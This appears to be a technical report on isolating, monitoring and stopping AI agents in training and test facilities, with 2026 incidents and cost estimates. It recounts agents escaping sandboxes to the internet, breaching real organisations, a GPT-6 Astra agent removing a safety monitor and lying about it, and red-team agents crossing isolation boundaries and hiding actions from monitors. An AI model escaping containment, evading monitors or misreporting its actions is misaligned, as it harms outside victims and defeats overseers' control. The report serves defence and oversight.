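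The argument is plausible, especially for users who can program, but it is based on experience, and the paper doesn't measure how often workarounds happen or how much time users lose at each tier. Usability has since become part of a shared British design for such environments, and the first version includes recommendations from *Trusted Research Environment users* (2023) as a principle.

Operating all five tiers has been harder than defining them. The Alan Turing Institute's current software provides four levels of technical control, and the institute doesn't currently support Tier 4. Its *Turing security configuration* requires users to connect through the institute's private network at Tier 2 and from certain secure spaces at Tier 3.

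The institute's guide is weakest as a precedent for AI agents, because it assumes users are generally trustworthy and warns that its technical controls can't fully protect against those who aren't. An operator can copy its classification process and its separate environments, but needs stronger sandboxes for agents.

### One model for different customers

Companies also give customers different levels of access to the same model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI gives only a small group access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions.

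An operator can provide this kind of access without training a second model. The harness checks who the customer is, then applies the classifiers, tools and usage limits set for that customer. But if the model refuses because of its training, changing the classifiers won't be enough, and the operator may need a second set of weights for approved customers.

Either way, the customer's account becomes a security boundary. If 200 approved organisations each have 20 accounts, and intruders take over one account in 1,000 each year, they would get the full abilities through four accounts a year. Hardware security keys and short-lived credentials make accounts harder to take over, and a quota limits how much an intruder can do before someone notices.

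An approved company might also build the model into its own product and give access to people the developer never vetted. The approval should therefore name the permitted users and purpose as well as the company, and lapse if the users or purpose change.

Protection against theft can't vary between customers in the same way, because whoever steals the weights can run them without the safeguards. So the copies of the model that serve the public need the same security level as those that serve the approved group.

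## Monitoring, stopping and testing the separation

Any of these barriers can fail without anyone noticing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before an alert led the company to investigate. An operator therefore needs a routine for finding failures and limiting the damage:

1. Software outside the workload records what the workload does.
2. A monitor compares the record with the workload's permitted activity and flags any boundary violation.
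3. The flag pages someone with the authority to stop the workload.
4. The workload stops, automatically if the violation is serious.
5. Staff preserve the evidence before anyone cleans the machines.
6. Staff repair the boundary and test both the repair and the alarms before restarting.

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices that cover much the same steps.

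### Checking isolation before a run

An *isolation check* is a program that runs in the sandbox before the agent does and tries to reach systems outside it. It needs the same system image, identity and network rules as the agent, because a check run from an engineer's machine would test different rules. The program tries to contact an outside address, look up an outside domain name, send a request out through each permitted service and connect to another run's sandbox. The operator also keeps a server on the public internet that records the requests it receives, since a request can leave the facility even if the sandbox receives only an error message.

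A broken check would also report that nothing got out. To rule this out, the operator can run the same program in a sandbox with a deliberately open connection, where it should reach the server. The control plane starts the agent only if the program reaches the server from the open sandbox but not from the closed one. Network settings can change during a run, so the check has to repeat. If it runs every ten minutes, a route that opens by accident stays open for five minutes on average before the check finds it.

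In summer 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had breached real organisations from third-party test environments, according to SC Media. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the machines connected to the live internet, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* A single test request from those machines to an outside server would probably have revealed the mistake. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, so an operator can't rely on victims to report a breach.

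OpenAI had a similar failure in a test with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet, and the model attacked a real website whose name matched that of an invented target. An isolation check should therefore also confirm that every target's name resolves to a machine inside the test. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed all came from one fault in one test scenario.

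Reading a sample of the logs would probably have missed Anthropic's cases. If each case was a single run, about one run in 47,000 was affected, and a random sample of 1,000 would have had a 2 percent chance of including an affected run. A full search is much easier if every run has a record of its environment version, network policy, targets, model and safeguards, as SC Media recommends. When someone finds a fault in an environment, software can list every run that used it. SC Media would also require outside evaluators to notify every customer whose runs used the faulty environment, even if another customer's test revealed the fault.

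### Detecting a boundary violation

An operator can monitor a workload at four layers: the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. Harness logs can show a request for a forbidden tool, host logs a process gaining administrator rights, and network logs an unexpected connection. At these three layers, software can often check an action against a fixed rule without judging what the model intended. Monitoring the model is more useful when each action is allowed but together they lead out of the zone.

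OpenAI monitors its models in stages. Detectors examine a model's internal activity for every *token*, a word or part of a word, it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams with its highest-priority alert.

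Even a very accurate monitor can produce too many alerts. Beam's training involved about 3.5 million attempts a day. If a monitor raised one false alarm per 100,000 attempts, staff would get 35 false alarms a day, and reviewing each for half an hour would take more than 17 hours. If one attempt in a million crossed a boundary and the monitor caught them all, only about one alert in 11 would be real. Fixed network and host rules help staff decide which alerts to examine first, because a connection that should be impossible needs attention regardless of the model's reasoning.

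*Decoy credentials* produce fewer false alarms. A decoy is a key that opens nothing and that no legitimate task needs. The operator places decoys where an agent could find them only after crossing a boundary, such as in another run's sandbox or on the host, and raises an alert if anyone tries to use one. Using a different decoy in each location also lets the operator tell which boundary failed. If half the keys in a large store are decoys, an agent that tries four at random has about a 94 percent chance of using at least one.

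Decoys don't detect an agent that crosses a boundary without using any keys. A model could also learn to recognise them if they are used repeatedly in training, so the operator should vary their appearance and location.

The workload must also be unable to tamper with its monitor. The Vanguard USA reports that a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor during OpenAI's internal coding work and then lied about it. If the monitor runs on separate machines and receives its records through a one-way link, an agent that controls its own sandbox can't switch the monitor off. The agent might still send misleading text or stop the records from arriving, so missing records should raise an alert too.

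### The failed stop on September 20

In September, OpenAI detected a violation quickly but took much longer to stop the run. An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, and direct requests to other search engines failed. The agent then got out through the misconfigured name resolver and sent at least 20 queries to a public chatbot.

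The monitor flagged the activity within 15 minutes. A reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack within three minutes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI. OpenAI's August rules had given staff 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the run.

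*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and although the second was right, detecting the breach was not enough to end it. The known damage was small, but with a faster connection the delay in ending the breach could have been much more harmful.

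Acknowledging an alert can start a countdown, after which software stops the run unless a reviewer has recorded why it is safe to continue. Acknowledgement alone shouldn't silence the alert indefinitely. Serious violations should stop the run without a countdown, because people may not be able to respond in time. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

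### Stop controls outside the workload

A stop command is unreliable if it has to pass through software that the agent might control. Deleting a sandbox from inside the same machine, for example, may not work if the agent already has administrator rights there. The operator needs several ways to stop a workload from outside:

| Control | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Serving process stops answering | New commands from the model | Programs that the model has already started |
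| Host freezes the sandbox | Programs inside it | Programs that have moved elsewhere |
| Separate network equipment drops traffic | Communication with other systems | Work on the local machine |
| Identity service revokes credentials | New access to protected systems | Sessions that those systems don't recheck |

Using all four at once covers most of the gaps. Each should work without the others, so that an agent can't disable them all by taking over one service.

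Stopping can also be the default. For example, a controller could give the workload permission to run for one minute and renew it only while the monitor is working and no serious alert is open. When the permission expires, the serving process, host and network each stop the workload without waiting for a command. This protects against a failed monitor or a lost stop message, but not against a controller that keeps issuing permission by mistake. Stopping by default can also interrupt safe work. A ten-minute monitor failure would idle Beam's 6,144 training GPUs, losing 1,024 GPU-hours.

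The operator also has to decide how much to stop. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Stopping everything is safer for outsiders but interrupts unrelated work, including services that customers depend on. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an operator who can't see how far an incident has spread may have to suspend far more than necessary.

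The operator can use the graph of connections described earlier to limit which workloads it stops. It can immediately stop the flagged workload, every workload that one could have reached, and any others that use the same faulty boundary. Staff can then release each workload once they have confirmed from the records that the incident didn't affect it. If the graph is incomplete, stopping the whole zone is safer.

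### Evidence and restarting

Shutting down a sandbox can erase the evidence of what happened inside it. Once its network access and credentials are disabled, the host can freeze the sandbox and copy its memory and disk to storage that no workload can change. Investigators also need the checkpoint, the harness version, the network rules and a timed record of every action, including those a barrier blocked. Rerunning the task can't replace the original record because the model may behave differently.

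The US agencies recommend that people verify the main facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. Models from the same family could overlook the same deception. Investigators should also search for anything the agent left behind, such as an account, a scheduled program or a message for another agent, because these can remain after the original sandbox is gone.

Logs are often deleted too soon. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical retention period, but OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. With 90-day retention, an organisation that learned of a breach after 84 days would have six days to save the earliest logs. Keeping every log indefinitely would also be risky, because logs can contain secrets. It would be better to keep detailed logs for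 a fixed period, keep a short record of each run for longer, and suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

Before a restart, staff should test the whole chain from detection to alert to stop. They can trigger a harmless violation in a copy of the environment and measure how long the system takes to detect it, alert someone and stop the run. Separate tests of the monitor and the stop button could both pass even if the link between them is broken. The operator should also repeat the full test during normal operation. If staff test a stop control every 30 days, a failure will go unnoticed for 15 days on average.

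After the September incident, OpenAI addressed the boundary that had failed by limiting its name resolver to approved names and record types and adding blocks in two independent layers. It also reviewed its monitoring and automatic stopping. It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. This was a sensible precaution because a model may learn to avoid the monitor if training penalises only the violations that the monitor catches. For this reason, the US agencies recommend that recovery neither reinforce the behaviour nor make later misconduct harder to detect.

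### When several layers fail together

Suppose an agent has to get past three layers to reach the internet, and each layer fails 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose 5 percent of each layer's failures come from a single cause that disables all three, such as a faulty update. That cause occurs 0.5 percent of the time. Each layer's other failures occur 9.5 percent of the time and coincide by chance about 0.09 percent of the time. Adding the two gives:

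(0.05 × 0.1) + (0.95 × 0.1)³ ≈ 0.0059

All three layers therefore fail together about 0.59 percent of the time, nearly six times the rate in the first calculation. A fourth layer with the same shared cause would reduce this only to 0.51 percent. Halving the shared portion of failures, from 5 to 2.5 percent, would reduce it to 0.34 percent without adding a layer.

These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to measure because complete failures are rare. The calculation also treats failures as random, although an agent may look for a single fault that gets it through every layer. The calculation is still useful for deciding where to spend effort, because replacing one of two barriers that share a weakness can be better than adding a third.

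Organisations can also fail for the same reason. A single faulty scenario from Irregular affected several customers, even though each may have had its own security team. A second evaluator would help only if it used a different environment.

### OpenAI's red-teaming

*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to defeat a system's defences. After the September incident, OpenAI set teams of agents, powered by its models with the strongest hacking abilities, to look for weaknesses in isolated copies of its research infrastructure. The agents had access to the code and configuration details, and their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal boundaries and passing information between separate environments. OpenAI described the results on October 23. Diario TI reports that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens.

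The agents got through several kinds of boundary:

| Boundary that gave way | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Virtual machines around sandboxes | Reported the flaws and fixed them in several virtual-machine systems |
| Limits on services with outside connections | Patched software, tightened network rules and informed vendors |
| Separation between agents on a shared processor | Added monitoring for models that try to collaborate |

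The last response makes communication through the processor cache easier to detect but doesn't remove the channel. The agents in this test exchanged only made-up secrets, but dedicated hosts would better protect real secrets.

The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression library that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone recognised it as a security flaw, but didn't publish fixed versions until October 21. A facility that installed only official releases would have remained exposed for about eight months after the correction. The operator therefore has to confirm which version each machine is running, as well as whether a fix exists.

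ETV Bharat quotes OpenAI's statement that the agents found no internet route they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". A route could still have existed if it was difficult to use or if a monitor would have noticed the activity. Safety would then depend on stopping an agent after detection, which had failed on September 20.

The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign continued. This is encouraging, but they may simply have run out of flaws that their models could recognise. An operator can estimate how many remain by giving two teams the same environment without letting them share results. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is:

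20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different flaws, so an estimated five remain. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two teams using the same model would probably overlook the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws nobody knows about today. It has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming and made the tests part of the safety cases for frontier training and evaluation.

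METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. Their finding makes it harder to rely on the claim about concealment, because that claim depends on the monitors being reliable.

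### The US agencies' practices

The October practices use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order requires it in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* groups the ten practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Give agents little access, use single-use infrastructure, rehearse incidents and assess risk before a run |
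| Detect | 3 and 4 | Monitor all four layers, place decoys and attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Save evidence, stop affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from trusted copies and prove that the controls work before restarting |
| Report | 8 to 10 | Inform affected parties, government and, where appropriate, the public |

The agencies advise operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls. They want senior leaders to accept the risk before a run starts or resumes. The Vanguard USA adds that a monitor failure or tampering should also be grounds for shutdown. The agencies recommend using AI systems for red-teaming only where an action outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. OpenAI's use of isolated copies fits that advice.

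The practices define an *SI control incident* as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A *near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. An agent that finds a way out on its own may therefore cause a control incident, but one that follows an attacker's hidden instructions does not. The distinction helps investigators identify the cause, but a stop control should respond the same way in both cases, because traffic crossing a forbidden boundary is equally dangerous.

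In TechRadar's article, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticises the practices for leaving identity systems out of the monitoring layers. Access keys and service accounts often determine what an agent can do, and the services that check them keep logs that the agent can't easily alter. An operator can add identity monitoring as a fifth layer. The executive also objects that the practices are written mainly for AI developers, even though many of the victims weren't running the agents that harmed them.

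Notification is especially important for organisations outside the facility. Since the July breach, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to Diario TI. The agencies recommend informing everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't its final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their security staff. Those records can help a victim find a stolen key or hidden account that would remain after the original workload was stopped.

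## What separation costs and what it does to usefulness

Barriers and monitors take up machines and staff time, and some of them make a model less useful or a test less informative. The easiest cost to calculate is machines sitting idle because they are in the wrong zone.

### Idle accelerators

Suppose each of the imaginary facility's four zones needs 200 accelerators on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 40. If demand follows a bell curve, a zone that reserves 280 accelerators, two standard deviations above its average, will run short about 2.3 percent of the time.

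A single pool for all four zones needs fewer accelerators because a busy period in one zone often coincides with a quiet one in another. If the zones' demands are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of zones. For *n* zones with average demand *m*, standard deviation *s* and a reserve of *k* standard deviations:

separate zones = n × (m + ks) = 4 × (200 + 2 × 40) = 1,120

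one pool = nm + ks√n = 4 × 200 + 2 × 40 × 2 = 960

Separation therefore requires 160 more accelerators and gives worse service. At any moment, the chance that at least one of the four zones is short of accelerators is about 9 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the pool.

The saving from a pool depends on the zones being busy at different times. If their demands rise and fall together, for example because a new model brings extra work to all four at once, the pool needs 1,120 accelerators too. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of zones, it needs 1,053.

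Moving only some of the nodes between zones can recover most of the difference. The facility could give each zone 200 permanent accelerators and keep a shared reserve of about 175, for a total of 975. But each node needs cleaning before it changes zones. If cleaning takes an hour, the delay hardly matters in a three-day surge, but in a two-hour surge the node arrives when the surge is half over.

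Moving nodes between some zones is also unsafe. If nodes from the contained execution zone can't enter the other zones, it needs its own 280 accelerators. The other three zones can share 739, which brings the total to 1,019 and recovers 101 of the 160.

Demand from large training runs doesn't fit the bell curve, because each run needs all its accelerators at once and releases them together. The operator can schedule these runs in advance, so they need a smaller reserve. It can also fill idle machines with low-priority jobs that have the same labels, as Reflection does with its spare nodes. Each separate zone averages 80 idle accelerators, which can do a lot of useful work if the low-priority jobs can stop at short notice.

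### The computing cost of monitoring

Strong sandboxes slow some programs, but monitoring a frontier model may use more computing power than sandboxing it. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors, which is the computing a model does to produce its outputs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a company spokesperson who said the figure reflects internal research, so it may not apply to customers' use.

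How much monitoring adds to a whole training run depends on how much of the run is inference. Beam's reinforcement learning used 3.9 to 5.4 inference GPUs for every training GPU. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring would have added 16 or 17 percent to the run's total compute. Pretraining involves very little inference, so this kind of monitoring would add almost nothing to it.

The amount of extra computing probably depends largely on how often OpenAI's lightweight detectors pass a session to the automated investigators, which use far more computing. Suppose the detectors add 2 percent to the computing that sessions use, and investigating a session takes twice as much computing as the session itself. If the detectors flag 9 percent of sessions, the investigations add another 18 percent, for a total of 20 percent. Halving the flags would reduce the total to 11 percent. Better detectors can therefore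 save computing as well as staff time, provided they don't miss more real violations.

### Pauses and migration

OpenAI's new security standards also delayed its research. After the July breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It said that meeting the standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for the cost.

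Beam's reinforcement learning took about four weeks, so a two-week pause would have lengthened that phase by half. If all 6,144 GPUs used for its pretraining had sat idle for those two weeks, the loss would have been about 2.1 million GPU-hours, nearly two-thirds of what pretraining used. OpenAI probably left a much smaller share of its machines idle, because it kept some research running under stronger controls.

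Resuming work took longer than the pause because OpenAI reviewed workloads one at a time, and many needed changes first. Suppose 200 workloads are waiting and reviewers can clear five each working day. The last one waits 40 days, and the average wait is 20. If 40 of the workloads are safety research and go first, as OpenAI's did, they wait an average of 4 days and the rest wait an average of 24. The average for all 200 is still 20 days, so putting safety research first shortens its wait by making everything else wait longer.

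Standard environments would shorten the queue. If the 200 workloads used only ten configurations, reviewers could examine each configuration once and let software confirm that each job matched one of them. This works less well for research that needs unusual tools, and reviewers are most likely to find something new in that research.

Anthropic had similar delays after its models breached three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused external cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests of them, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring tools.

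### What a disconnected test can miss

A model tested without internet access can't download tools, read documentation or look up known flaws as a human attacker can, so it may fail a test that it would otherwise pass. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that it is unclear how well results in one setting carry over to another. Failure in a disconnected test is therefore weak evidence for putting a workload in a lower risk tier.

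Limits on compute can also hide a model's abilities. AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's compute changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A dangerous model could look safe if its testers only had access to the smallest compute tier.

AISI's connected cyber tests avoided the limits of an offline test but put outsiders at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models made 122 runs in virtual machines, with the developers' cyberattack classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

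Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 percent) went outside the test, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). These percentages are unreliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity. One agent also left accounts and instructions on the public internet, and later agents found and used them. The internet connection therefore broke the separation between runs and made the test less accurate, since an agent that uses another's work no longer gives an independent result.

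The activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on July 28. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also stopped related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Some tests did not resume for about two months.

AISI said it had once considered open internet access an acceptable risk but hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Each of its planned changes addressed a weakness the incident had revealed.

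| Weakness in July | AISI's change |
|---|---|
| Agents had open internet access by default | Narrower network controls, with a reason required for any internet access |
| General security monitoring noticed the activity days later | Monitoring of each test as it runs, able to flag or block actions |
| Faulty instructions made some agents think they had to go outside the task's limits | Checks that each task is solvable as intended, with limits on what an agent can do if it ignores them |

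The first change will make some tests less realistic, but simulation can make up for part of that. Google tests the browsing agent in its Chrome browser on thousands of imitation websites. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* explains that the agent requests a site's real address, and a local proxy returns the imitation. If the address were obviously fake, the model might detect the test and behave differently. Each run also starts from the same clean copy, so for ordinary browsing, a disconnected test can give more consistent results than one on the live web, which changes constantly. Simulation is a weaker substitute in hacking tests, where much of a model's ability may lie in finding something the designers overlooked.

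Simulation can still reveal dangerous behaviour. On September 28, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. All the attacks were simulated, so nobody outside was at risk, but the rate might differ in real use.

Cutting a model off from the network also doesn't stop it from working out that it is in a test. In an experiment AISI published in April, researchers told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to learn what it could about where it was running and why. The agent had no outside network access except a connection to language models. It still identified AISI by name, worked out the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of research there. An agent without those instructions might not look so hard, but testers should still remove names and old project files from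 the sandbox.

The operator can estimate how much disconnection lowers a score by testing an older, less dangerous model with and without approved internet tools. If the older model solves 36 of 100 tasks with the tools and 30 offline, a new model's offline score should be more than 6 points below the threshold before the operator treats it as safe. The gap may be larger for the new model, which could make better use of the same tools. Copying the most useful tools and documentation into the sandbox before testing would reduce the gap.

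### When staff work around the controls

Staff can also defeat separation by moving their work somewhere more convenient. Arenas and colleagues call this a workaround breach. At an AI company, an engineer might copy a checkpoint to a less restricted cluster or describe a hacking test as ordinary debugging.

There is little evidence on how often controls lead to workarounds. Arenas and colleagues give no counts. The FAR.AI speaker says researchers keep model weights on laptops, but those researchers may not have broken any rule. It is reasonable to expect workarounds, but there is no good basis for predicting how many a particular control will cause.

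The time controls take is easier to measure. If a researcher moves files out of a zone eight times a day and waits 15 minutes each time, the waits take up two hours a day. For 500 researchers, that is 1,000 hours a day, equivalent to 125 full-time staff. Some can do other work while they wait, but others will look for ways around the controls.

A stricter rule can make the facility less secure if staff work around it. Suppose a rule prevents eight leaks a year through the approved route but leads to ten through copies that staff make elsewhere. The transfer service's records would show an improvement, although total leaks had risen by two. To detect this, the operator can search storage for unapproved checkpoints and ask staff anonymously which controls they avoid. A sharp fall in transfer requests after a new rule is also a warning sign if the amount of research stays the same.

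Technical blocks prevent some shortcuts, but each one can also make the approved route more frustrating. It is usually better to speed up that route first, for example by automatically approving plain test scores, and then block the remaining shortcuts.

### The dispute over disconnection

In October 2026, a group of scientists proposed in an open letter that organisations should by default disconnect any model they develop, operate or test that can find and exploit software flaws. According to Infocom, the letter has 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If a model remained connected, its permissions would have to reflect how poorly anyone can predict its behaviour. In the letter, which has no legal force, the signatories also call for an international body to set containment standards, record failures and later publish them.

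Some security specialists would go further. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach that air gaps are no longer optional because agents will look for flaws that let them reach the next system. Some of the firms Alspach interviewed would benefit from stricter requirements. World Wide Technology, for example, already offers customers a separate place to test advanced models.

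Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating data centres from the internet would require research teams at sites around the world. He doubts that the extra security would justify the cost and operational burden.

Staffing alone could be expensive. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes 336 staff hours a week, or 8.4 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays. Ten sites would need at least 84 staff, in addition to the researchers.

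The two sides may not disagree as much as they seem to, because "disconnected" can describe two arrangements.

| | Physical disconnection | No live internet for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | None | Some, for staff and supporting services |
| How staff work | On site | On site or remotely |
| How data enters and leaves | On drives | Through controlled connections |
| What could go wrong | Someone adds a connection or carries in an infected drive | A wrong setting or a flaw in a service opens a route |

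Infocom explains the letter's term, "airgapping", as disconnection from the internet. That could mean physical disconnection, which is what Adler's objection applies to, or the arrangement OpenAI has chosen for training, which uses an offline copy of the web in place of live pages.

The failures of 2026 are good evidence that this second arrangement is hard to get right. OpenAI's package service and its name resolver both gave agents a route to the internet, and a misunderstanding left Anthropic's models connected during supposedly offline tests. Either correct network rules or physical disconnection would have prevented all three failures, but physical disconnection is much easier to check than thousands of settings. AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access.

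How much work an operator disconnects may therefore matter more than whether it uses air gaps. The letter's description fits leading general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, so physically disconnecting every workload that uses them would affect much of a company's research and all of its customers. A site for only the most dangerous cyber tests could be far smaller. Beam's one terabyte of weights would fit in two nodes with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators each, leaving some memory for running the model. More agents would need more nodes, but staffing one test site is a much smaller burden than the one Adler describes.

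A physically disconnected site would need its own monitors, stop controls and spare parts. Disconnection would not prevent someone from stealing the weights on a drive, nor would it protect other computers on the same site.

### One strict standard or several tiers

An operator could avoid labelling workloads by giving them all the strictest protection. Any job could then in principle use any accelerator, which would remove the idle capacity that separate zones require. But some jobs would be under stricter controls than they need.

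To compare these costs using the earlier figures, suppose strict monitoring adds 20 percent to a workload's demand for accelerators and only one of the four zones needs that monitoring.

| Design | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|
| Strict monitoring everywhere, with one pool | 1,152 |
| Strict monitoring in one zone, with four separate zones | 1,176 |
| Strict monitoring in one zone, with nodes that can move freely | 1,009 |

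If no nodes are moved, the tiered design needs slightly more accelerators than the uniform one. Tiering saves hardware only if the operator can recover most of the idle capacity.

The better argument for tiers is that applying the same strict controls to every system would make many of them useless. The coding assistant needs access to the company's source code, and a public chatbot needs a connection to its customers. A cyber test needs neither, so the operator can remove both connections without making the test much worse. The British security think tank RUSI (2026) worked with 39 experts on a matrix that relates the risks to the kinds of access given to outside evaluators. With such a matrix, an evaluator who only needs to question a model doesn't have to receive its weights.

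Tiers also create opportunities for mistakes. AISI used narrow network controls in all its other evaluations, but the test that went wrong had open access. OpenAI moved from approving live internet access case by case to a general ban during frontier training. If a facility starts 10,000 workloads a day and assigns 1 percent of them too low a tier, 100 workloads run with too little protection each day.

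A protection should therefore apply to every workload if it is inexpensive and rarely interferes with useful work. Separate identities, outside stop controls and a ban on workloads changing their own labels meet that test for almost every job. The operator can also ban live internet access for all frontier training and dangerous-capability tests, since OpenAI now considers such access unnecessary for most of that work. Dedicated hosts, two-person approval and physical disconnection can be reserved for workloads whose risk scores justify the expense.
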